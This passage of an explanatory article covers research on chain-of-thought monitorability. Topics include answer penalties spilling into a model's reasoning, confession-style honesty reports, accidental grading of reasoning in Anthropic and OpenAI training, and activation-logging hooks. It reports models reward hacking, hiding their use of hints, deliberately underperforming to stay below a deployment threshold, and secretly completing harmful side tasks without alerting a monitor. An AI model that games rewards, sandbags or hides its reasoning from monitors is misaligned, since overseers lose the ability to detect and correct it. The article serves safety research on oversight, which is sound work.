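In the second task, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing out the fully expanded derivative in its answer. The expanded derivative disappeared from its reasoning as well as its answer, so Drori and colleagues acknowledge that the model changed how it reasons and wasn't hiding the step. The prompt included examples that used the product rule, which doesn't require the expanded form.

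In the third setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers the researchers had again randomized. A hint in the prompt revealed the correct answer, for example by saying that a professor had named it. After training with a penalty for mentioning the hint in its answer, the model mentioned the hint much less often in its reasoning but still used it to choose answers, so the reasoning no longer accurately recorded how the model reached them.

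The team's earlier *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT research note* gives an example of such a change. At the start of training, the model writes in its reasoning that the script's stored answer is 7. Later, it works through the puzzle again without mentioning the script. When the penalty covered only the phrase "ground truth", the model usually wrote "answer" instead, which a reader would still understand. The results from penalties that used a judge are therefore better evidence of lost monitorability than the results from penalties that banned a word.

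In the note, the share of tasks the model passed also fell with the judge's penalty, from 93.8% to 82.6%. In one run with four times as much training, the model passed 87% of tasks, while the judge's score for its reasoning fell to 0.05. The spillover may grow with longer training, but a single run isn't enough to establish that.

### Reward Targeting, and Mind and Face

Each cause of spillover has its own repair. Reward Targeting removes the penalty from the term that trains the reasoning. If T is the reward for the task and P the (negative) penalty, the contribution of each output becomes

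T · ∇log p(c | x) + (T + P) · ∇log p(a | x, c)

In the example with the file, every attempt has a T of 1, so training no longer favors reasoning that leaves the file out. But the same weights still produce both the reasoning and the answer, so habits can carry over from the answer to the reasoning.

Mind and Face, an idea from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two models. The mind writes the reasoning, and the face reads it and writes the answer. Training the face to avoid mentioning the file can't change the mind's weights. But on its own, this repair still trains the mind on the full reward, which reinforces reasoning that leads the face to a well-scored answer. A developer has to combine the repairs to close both routes.

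The table compares the penalty alone with the penalty plus both repairs. The figures are approximate averages over 10 runs. The reward is the training reward, T + P.

| Setting | Reward, no repair | Reasoning flagged, no repair | Reward, both repairs | Reasoning flagged, both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, banned word | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 85% |
| Script, judge | 0.45 | 6% | 0.53 | 21% |
| Polynomials | High | Near 0% | 1.0 | 26% |
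| Hints | High | Low | Near 0 | About the same as without a penalty |

The repairs worked well with the script and the polynomials. In the hints task, they kept the reasoning informative, but the model lost nearly all of its reward. Each repair alone reduced the reward less but left the reasoning less informative. Because the training reward combines two quantities, a value near zero could come from wrong answers, from correct answers that mentioned the hint, or from both. The repairs improved both monitorability and task performance in only two of the three settings, although the paper's abstract describes them as improving both together.

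Reward Targeting also needs a reward with separate parts. A developer who adds a penalty to a test score can easily leave the penalty out of one term. But if users rate whole answers, a single number covers correctness, tone and everything else, so there is no obvious part to remove.

Mind and Face needs extra computation and memory. The program has to hold two sets of weights, and the face has to process the prompt and reasoning from scratch before it can continue. In the earlier note, runs took 30% longer without optimization, and the method should never need more than twice the resources of a single model. The face might be a smaller model, since its job is easier.

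### Small models and easy tasks

Readers of the research note objected that Qwen3-4B is a small model and may barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer. A model that treats them as one text would apply what it learns about one to the other. Larger models might separate them better, but the largest model in the later paper had only 14 billion parameters.

The tasks also required little written reasoning. A model that has seen the stored answer can submit it without writing anything about where it came from. Other researchers had found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning, and Drori and colleagues say their results don't contradict this. Their models left things out or wrote misleading reasoning, but did not learn to hide necessary steps in a code. One reader proposed a harder version of a puzzle from the note that would require the model to combine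 several rules. If the reasoning stayed readable there, the danger would be limited to steps the model can skip.

The result holds despite these objections, though they limit how far it extends. The first banned words the researchers tried produced spillover, so they didn't have to search for a setup that would. In every setting, whenever the penalized feature became rarer in the answers while the task reward rose, it also became rarer in the reasoning. OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra also suggest that the number of tasks that need no written reasoning is growing. Drori and colleagues recommend testing for spillover in the most advanced models and in developers' existing safety training.

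### When the reward misses the purpose of the task

A penalty isn't necessary for answer-only grading to make reasoning less informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewarded answers for the wrong thing and left the reasoning ungraded. They trained three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the model earned a reward only for exceeding it.
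- The model scored two responses that people liked equally, but earned the most for favoring the one written by Google's Gemini.
- The model wrote a program, but earned a reward only if the program passed some tests and failed others.

Models trained on the wrong reward produced such answers 87% of the time, compared with an average of 5% for control models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of these answers. In the word-limit task, some answers ran to three times the limit while the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In the scoring task, the reasoning rarely mentioned who had written the responses, and a stronger monitor did no better than a weaker one.

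In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the record itself changed. In the word-limit task, the reasoning mostly kept to what the prompt asked for, but the answers moved away from it. Reward Targeting couldn't help with this because there is no penalty to remove. Mind and Face probably wouldn't help either, since the face could learn to exceed the limit whatever the mind wrote.

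Yan and Hewitt's own fix trains the model to state what the reward favors. After a first training run, another model reads high-reward and low-reward answers and writes a description of what earns reward. The researchers then train the original model again with this description in half of the prompts, but update its weights as if the description hadn't been there, so the model learns to mention it unprompted. The monitor then caught 85% of rewarded misbehavior, up from 18%, but it also wrongly flagged more reasoning from correctly trained models, especially in the scoring task.

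### A report with a reward of its own

OpenAI's other design leaves the reasoning alone and adds a second record. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write what OpenAI calls confessions. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a three-part report. The report must list the stated and implied instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assess whether the answer met each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

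A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. If r is the report and H(r) its score for honesty, each sampled output contributes

R(a) · ∇log p(c, a | x) + H(r) · ∇log p(r | x, c, a)

H never multiplies the answer's term, so training doesn't favor answers that are easy to report on. Admitting a violation can't lower the reward for the answer, because R never multiplies the report's term. A model that cheats and then admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

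Keeping the rewards separate is easier with a report than with reasoning. The report comes after the answer and contributes nothing to it, so the developer loses nothing by separating them.

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without this separation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on an arithmetic puzzle, starting from a version that already tended to admit failure. They rewarded only correct solutions, but applied the reward to the whole output, including any admission. Training makes every token of a failed attempt less likely, and honest admissions of failure appear only in failed attempts, so the admissions become less likely too. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, the share of failures that the model admitted rose by an average of 19 percentage points when the researchers shielded the admission from the task reward.

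But shielding did not make the behavior predictable. Across 20 repeats of the unshielded training, the model admitted between 26% and 90% of its failures, while the share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%. In a separate test, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, and so how it rounded them, moved the share of failures admitted between 19% and 85%. Follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs of runs didn't show that shielding reliably narrowed the spread.

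Another experiment by Feng and colleagues gives some reason to reward reports explicitly. They taught the model to use a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", with no rule for when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A behavior seems much more likely to survive if training specifies it clearly. OpenAI's design specifies when the report should appear and what it should contain.

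### How often violations went unreported

OpenAI tested its model on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior such as cheating on tests, ignoring instructions and making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it 4.4% of the time, which appears to be a share of all answers, not of violations. If so, the reports would have missed 22% of violations if the model had broken instructions in 20% of its answers, and about 9% if it had done so in half of them.

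OpenAI also tested whether the report stays accurate when the model learns to exploit the reward for its answer. The task was to write a text with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. A weak judge model, which was bad at counting words, graded both the answer and the report. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which the judge often marked as correct. During training, the judge became worse at spotting wrong word counts, but the reports became more accurate, and by the end the model reported nearly every violation.

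This is the most direct evidence that a report can stay truthful while the answer deteriorates. But OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment without rewarding the reports. Violations that come from a specific learned trick may be easier for a model to describe than miscounts, so the reports might have improved even without the reward.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared a model's reports before and after a newer round of training. The reports changed little when the model had behaved well. After misbehaving, though, the model more often said it had failed to meet a goal because of the misbehavior, where it had previously said it was unsure.

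On one test, however, the reports seemed to get worse after training. In this test, the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and some models respond by answering badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the threshold.

It is also unclear whether training made the reports more honest or just more thorough. The tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answers but gave it little reason to lie about this afterwards. When OpenAI's researchers read the violations that the reports had missed, they found no deliberate omissions before or after training. Most were missed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. More thorough reports are still useful, but a convincing test of honesty would apply the training to a model that lies in its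 reports and measure whether the lying stops.

### When an honest report earns more

Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the report's reward, even if the judge can be fooled. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time and a cheat 50% of the time, so cheating earns more. If a false report then convinces the judge 50% of the time and an honest one, with evidence of the cheat, 90% of the time, honesty earns more in the report, even though the judge is no harder to fool than the task's grader.

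The argument weakens when a violation is hard to see. Suppose the judge would notice some tampering only once in a thousand cases, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time. If the ordinary reward is 1, a false report earns 0.999 on average and an honest one earns 0.95. OpenAI is exploring a heavy penalty for leaving out tampering, and giving the judge more computation than the model. With these numbers, the penalty would have to be more than 49 times the ordinary reward for honest reports to earn more on average. Reports are therefore most reliable for obvious cheats, which other checks are also more likely to catch.

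The fixed format of these reports also limits them. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer the developers' questions honestly but reveal nothing about problems they didn't think to ask about, which a chain of thought might show. In tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, monitors often did worse with the report than with the reasoning, though the report sometimes helped. Reports have an advantage when there is little reasoning to read. In OpenAI's experiments, they still worked when the model answered without any chain of thought.

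### What shared weights leave open

The table sets the two designs side by side. "Record" means the reasoning in one case and the report in the other.

| Route of interference | Reasoning hidden from the grader | Separate report |
|---|---|---|
| A grader rewards the record's wording | Closed | Open, but the reward is for honesty |
| The answer's reward reinforces the record | Open, though Reward Targeting removes the penalty's part | Closed |
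| Training on the answer changes weights that also write the record | Open, unless Mind and Face separates the models | Open |
| The record influences the answer through the prefix | Open | Closed for the answer it describes |

Hiding the reasoning closes the first route only if the grader never sees it, which developers have not always managed. The last route is the reason for having a chain of thought. A report can't affect an answer that already exists, but if it stays in the conversation, it becomes part of the prefix for the next answer. An operator can prevent this by deleting the report before the user's next message.

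Because a model's answers and reports come from the same weights, training one can change the other. A model that learns to mislead a grader in its answers may also mislead in its reports, just as a penalty on answers carried over into reasoning in Drori and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had this problem when they tried to train a separate block of output that would always be honest. Models that had learned to lie about something in their answers also lied about it in the block, and none of the variants worked better than training the model to be more honest in general. Rewarding honest reports could also make the answers more honest or more cautious. Many developers would welcome that, but the recording mechanism would then have changed the behavior it records.

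A separate model could write the reports, as in Mind and Face, but Barak and colleagues consider it valuable to have the same model write both texts. That model can draw on the activations from its answer while it writes the report, including reasoning that it never put into words. Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps. They suggest comparing a model's reports on its own answers with its reports on a different model's answers. If the two were equally accurate, developers could use a separate model and lose little.

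## Reasoning graded by accident in released models

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to avoid rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning in training, because this can teach the model to leave things out of its reasoning. But both companies have found graders that had access to the reasoning, in some cases after releasing the models.

### Leaks at Anthropic

Reinforcement learning for a large model uses many environments. An environment is a set of tasks and the code that scores each of the model's attempts, or episodes. If the scoring code receives the whole transcript instead of just the answer, the reasoning can affect the reward.

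An outside critique by an AI safety organization, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes three incidents (CoT is short for chain of thought):

- Claude Opus 4's reasoning was open to graders, apparently because Anthropic had no clear position on whether to avoid this.
- A technical error exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.
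- Another error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of episodes. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to make clear that it still did not train on the chain of thought. The two 4.6 models came out later.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) traces the 8% to three kinds of environment: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The effect probably varied with the type of grader. Extra text would not affect code that checks whether a spreadsheet cell holds the right number. But some of the graders were preference models, which predict what people would like. These could give an answer a lower score because the reasoning before it looked bad.

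The company revised its figures in August. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new estimates:

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

These figures count only exposed episodes that Anthropic then used for training, which may be why Mythos Preview's share is now below 8%. They are also lower bounds. Anthropic says it previously believed it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more.

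### What the leak did to Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the leak had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping secrets. One result supporting this came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must carry out a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor. In transcripts with long reasoning, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts in the August report that the leak substantially damaged the model's monitorability, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

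The SHADE-Arena result is weak evidence about the cause because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, and that alone may explain the change. GPT-6 Astra also gained control over its reasoning, apparently without a leak.

A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested a more informative comparison, which is to check whether Mythos Preview controls its reasoning better in the three kinds of environment affected by the leak than in programming. Researchers would need to run the same comparison on a model without the leak, since models may control their reasoning differently in office work and programming anyway.

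In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so it was not storing information in the exact wording, which is one kind of damage the grading could have caused. The test can't show whether the model has stopped writing down certain thoughts.

### OpenAI's search of its past training

Redwood Research's post on Anthropic praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then found the same problem in the training of several of its recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. It had built a system that automatically detects when training grades the reasoning, and when it ran the system on past training runs, it found graders with access to the reasoning. These graders were language models that read and scored transcripts.

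OpenAI investigated and concluded that the leak was unlikely to have done much harm. It shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research for outside review. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes two lines of evidence.

One OpenAI analysis compares graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. Language models are sensitive to the wording of their instructions, so two graders may disagree even if neither sees the reasoning. OpenAI therefore compared pairs of graders that couldn't see it and had slightly different prompts. Graders with access agreed with graders without access about as often as these pairs agreed with each other. This comparison, which works like a second-sample control, shows that access to the reasoning had no large effect on the scores.

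The other evidence is a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, presumably without the leak, and the score was no different. This is the most direct test, but it was a single rerun, and results can vary a lot between repeats of the same training. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

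### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The score comes from earlier work at OpenAI. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, count reasoning as monitorable even if it doesn't describe everything that happens inside the model, as long as a monitor can work out the property in question, such as whether the model cheated. The basic formula is

monitorability = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone)

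A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and clears 95% of honest attempts scores 0.86. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues chose this formula because models misbehave at different rates, and the rate also changes during training. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheats and 99% of honest attempts. If half of 1,000 attempts are cheats, 99% of the monitor's flags are correct. If only 10 are cheats, it flags about 10 cheats and 10 honest attempts, so only half its flags are correct. Its score is 0.98 in both cases.

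To calculate the score, researchers need to know independently whether the property is present. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, which establish this in three ways:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems that experts believe have only a few possible solution methods. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the reasoning.
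- Outcome tests use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible and the code still passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

The intervention tests need an adjustment because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks one of four options 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint pointing to it. At least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71%, must be due to the hint. A monitor therefore receives the full detection score if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers.

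This rule is lenient. In the example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, so the hint causes 94% of the hinted answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of the answers caused by the hint and still receive a full score. If training made the reasoning less informative by that amount, this part of the score would not change. The problem shrinks when the model would rarely give the hinted answer without the hint, which is why Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

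The score also tends to rise with the length of the reasoning. During the training of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it rose at first and then mostly stayed level, largely in line with how much the models wrote. A small loss could therefore go unnoticed in a level score if the reasoning grew longer at the same time.

Guan and colleagues deliberately reduced monitorability in two models to check whether their tests would detect the loss. They rewarded one small model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, first because it wrote much less and later because it filled its reasoning with single words such as "Weasel". They penalized the second model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its score dropped slightly on the impossible programming tasks, but not in the other 12 evaluations. So the tests can detect a general loss of monitorability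 but may miss a narrow one.

### Fifteen episodes in a million

Redwood Research is worried about a narrow loss. In its review, it accepts that the leak had no large, easily measured effect, but argues that a small effect could still matter in a very large training run.

The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model's reasoning mentions that it has a harmful goal, such as gaining power, and the grader lowers the reward. The share of all episodes with such a penalty is

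1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. Over the course of training, the model might learn not to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

Neither line of evidence would reveal this. Redwood Research thinks two graders without access to the reasoning might plausibly disagree on 3% of episodes because of their prompts. Out of 10,000 episodes, they would disagree on about 300, and chance could easily move that number by 20 or 30. A grader that penalized one admission per 1,000 episodes would add only 10 disagreements. The monitorability score would also stay level, because a model can stop mentioning a goal and still write openly about hints, solution methods and cheating on tests.

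Such rare penalties could still change the model, because the other episodes need not counteract them. Graders without access to the reasoning don't reward admissions in it, so any consistent pressure on admissions would come from the few graders with access. Whether 15 in a million is enough depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI withholds for commercial reasons. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's training might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalized episodes would contain about 150 million tokens.

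The review gives the product as 1.5 in 10,000, ten times too high. The printed figure does fit another of the review's scenarios, in which seeing the reasoning changes the grader's score in 1% of the affected episodes. Redwood Research argues that even 1.5 in 10,000 of OpenAI's training could exceed the amount used in almost all research on how quickly monitorability declines. The correct figure weakens this argument for the rare admissions, though 150 million tokens is still a lot of training.

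OpenAI responds to the argument about scale with several experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research finds this compelling for those properties, but it expects some properties to change faster than others and wants experiments on rare admissions of misaligned goals.

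The experiment with three penalized topics can support either side. It shows that OpenAI's tests can miss narrow damage. But Guan and colleagues suspect that the penalty had little effect because the topics seldom came up during training, and an admission that appears once in 1,000 episodes would also give the model few examples to learn from.

OpenAI might also have noticed the admissions. If one in 1,000 episodes contained one, a run with millions of episodes would produce thousands of such transcripts, and people or monitoring models might well have come across some. OpenAI told Redwood Research that it considers the scenario unlikely but could not share its reasons.

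Redwood Research concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the leak would otherwise have raised about releasing these models. It estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the leak taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying. Even if it did, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, because the model would have to reason about carrying them out. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had such a goal.

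This verdict depends partly on trusting OpenAI. The company added answers to the most important questions in the first version of the review, but Redwood Research says the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of choosing what to report. Outside reviewers of Anthropic, from the AI evaluation organization METR, had less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but made no redactions.

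### Checking what the grader receives

If seeing the reasoning barely changes a grader's scores, the leak probably did little harm, but it is also hard to notice because the rewards look normal and the model keeps improving. Anthropic's error in the 4.6 models went undetected long enough to also affect Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research suggests having someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the scoring code receives. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is about 1 in 4,000. Redwood Research estimates that reading them would have taken a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It speculates that many teams at Anthropic built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

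Reading samples by hand is a poor way to find leaks that affect few episodes. If 0.2% of episodes are exposed, the revised figure for Opus 4.6, a sample of 100 has only an 18% chance of including one. At 0.01%, a 95% chance requires about 30,000 samples. Developers therefore need to automate the check.

One automatic test that Redwood Research proposes is to change only the reasoning in a transcript and check whether the reward changes. The program has to score each version several times, because a language model may give the same transcript different scores. A grader that reacts only to a rare admission in the reasoning would usually pass this test. Checking whether the grader has access to the reasoning avoids this weakness. For example, a program could insert a unique string into the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives. Better still, the training software could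 remove the reasoning before passing a transcript to any scoring code, so that a team would have to ask for access instead of remembering to block it.

Anthropic has introduced new controls that aim to reduce leakage to below 0.1% of episodes, according to the investment platform Webull. At that rate, the scenario with rare admissions would have one penalized episode per million instead of 15. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and built a classifier to monitor them. It modified the classifier so that training would not encourage the model to evade it.

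Checking the graders doesn't catch every way that training can put pressure on a model's reasoning. Developers also train new models to imitate transcripts from older ones, including the reasoning. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic selected some of these transcripts with filters that could see the reasoning. The older models had learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If a grader accidentally sees one model's reasoning, the effects can therefore carry over to later models even after developers fix the grader.

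Redwood Research thinks this inheritance, along with spillover from grading answers, may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It warns companies and activists against focusing too much on keeping reasoning out of the reward, because that may not be enough to keep the reasoning monitorable.

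## Hooks that log a model's internal values

Making a record can interfere with a model even if the record never reaches a grader. Companies usually run models on an inference server, a program that computes the next token for a whole batch of users' requests on each pass. Developers attach each hook to one point in this computation, such as the end of layer 16.

### Copying and replacing

A copying hook, which is all a probe needs, saves the activations at that point and passes them on unchanged. A steering vector needs a replacing hook, which passes on different numbers for the later layers to compute from. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that does both for vLLM, a widely used open-source server. The paper calls copying "passive programming" and replacing "active programming".

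In PyTorch, the software library in which developers write most models, a hook that records a layer's output and one that replaces it can differ by a single line. PyTorch replaces the output with any value the hook function returns, and leaves it unchanged if the function returns nothing. A logging function that mistakenly returns its own rounded copy of the output therefore replaces the original with that copy.

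A hook can also record the wrong values without changing the model's behavior. For Llama-type models, vLLM keeps a layer's output in two parts and adds them later. Khatri warns that a simple hook saves only the first part, which gives an error about as large as the values themselves. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, report three such bugs in their own tools. One probe overwrote its own data for each layer, one read memory the program had never filled, and one was on a path the model never used. All three ran without an error message and produced plausible numbers.

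### How copying can change a sum

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

The format used here holds about 16 significant digits. That is too few to hold both 10²⁰ and the 0.1 in one number, so the first line loses the 0.1.

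Language models often use a much shorter format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore leaves 256, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Servers normally add in a longer format and round to bfloat16 when they store the result, so the errors are usually smaller than this. But each activation is a sum of thousands of products, and each layer uses the previous layer's results, so the errors can still accumulate.

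Logging can change the order of addition or the rounding in several ways. The most direct is by splitting up a fused kernel, a small program on a graphics chip that carries out several steps at once and keeps the intermediate results in the longer format. If a hook needs one of those results, the server has to stop after that step, round the result and store it, and the next step starts from the rounded number.

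Servers also save time by recording the sequence of kernels for one pass as a CUDA graph and replaying it for every token. An ordinary hook is Python code outside that recording, so it doesn't run during a replay. The sample logging code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) therefore turns the graphs off. Running the same kernels one at a time would not change the sums, but turning off these optimizations can make the server use different kernels.

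An operator may also have to turn off speculative decoding, because hooks capture activations even for draft tokens that are later rejected. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Without it, the large model processes one new position per request instead of several, and the server may use different kernels for the smaller input.

The time that logging takes can also change the model's internal values. If four requests arrive per second and each takes five seconds, the server handles about 20 at once. If logging makes each request take 20% longer, it handles about 24. A different batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, as the next experiment shows. This is an example of the old probe effect, in which the delay added by logging changes what a program does.

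These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. If their logits are 18.002 and 18.001, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different prefix. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* by running 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again in changing batches, with 512 tokens per answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first mismatch, however, most answers diverged again almost immediately.

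When the program draws tokens at random, rounding matters less. If a token's probability changes from 67.00% to 67.01%, only about one draw in 10,000 comes out differently, and without a fixed seed the two texts would differ anyway.

### Eighty answers to one prompt

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely token. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines tested whether this produces the same answer every time. His study, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (published in the company's *Connectionism* series in September 2025), gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time.

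Nowrin reports in lecture slides on *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the model's 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", according to tianpan.co's *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026).

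The chip gives the same result every time it runs the same batch, but the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the study, this varying load is the main reason nearly all such services give inconsistent answers.

Batch size matters because the software divides up sums to keep the whole chip busy. With many requests, each processor core has a whole sum to add up. With few requests, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum into, say, four parts and then add the four subtotals. This adds the same numbers in a different order.

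Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, they always divide the work the same way. For attention, where the sum gets longer as the text does, they fix the size of each part instead of the number of parts. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Deterministic inference was slower. In a timing test that mbgsec quotes, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version 55, and a version with a better attention kernel 42, which is 62% longer than ordinary vLLM. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster implementation for SGLang, another open-source server, with an average slowdown of 34%. In one of its tests, ordinary SGLang produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials, and the deterministic mode produced only one. An operator can also set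 a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at temperatures above zero.

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens per second. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, the rate fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens normally, recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, and discards any that come out differently. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

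*CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape. In its tests, LLM-42 was about as fast as padding when few requests needed determinism, but slower than both padding and batch-invariant kernels when all requests did. Model evaluations usually need determinism for every request.

### Telling rounding from a real effect

An operator who turns on logging and gets different text at temperature zero can't yet conclude that the hook caused the difference. Wei and colleagues restarted a server without changing anything, and 2 of 8 answers differed between the two runs, so the comparison needs a second-sample control even at temperature zero.

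Rounding errors are unrelated to the tokens' meaning, so they should turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. Accuracy and refusal rates should therefore stay about the same over many prompts, although a single score can still change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can significantly change a model's responses. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

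Averaging over prompts doesn't help someone who is studying a single prompt. A hook that forces extra rounding does so in the same way on every run, so if the model is almost equally likely to refuse or to answer, the rounding could push it toward the same choice every time.

On a deterministic server, two runs on the same input without the hook produce identical results, so any difference that appears when the hook is turned on must come from the hook.

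Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested which hooks leave the output bit-for-bit identical, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM. In bfloat16, most hooks did not change the output, including those on the activations passed between layers and on the final logits. The exceptions were hooks on the queries and keys, from which attention computes how much each earlier position counts. These hooks broke up a fused kernel, but with 32-bit numbers they did not change the output either. The hooks could not record the attention scores themselves, because the fused attention kernel never stores them.

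The table covers only fused kernels in one small model. A hook that passes this test could still change the model's answers on a busy server by slowing the server down and changing how requests are batched.

### Capturing activations at speed

Yu and colleagues built DMI-Lib, a tool that avoids most of this slowdown by making the copy part of the CUDA graph. At each hook, the chip copies the values into a reserved area of its own memory and continues computing. A separate thread later moves the copies to the main computer and labels them by request and token.

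*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute, instead uses ordinary PyTorch hooks inside vLLM. The table lists published slowdowns. They come from different models and hardware, so only figures from the same source are directly comparable.

| Tool | Captured or measured | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib, by Yu and colleagues | Seven points in every layer | 0.4% to 6.8% |
| Ordinary PyTorch hooks, tested by Yu and colleagues | The same points | 34% to 60% |
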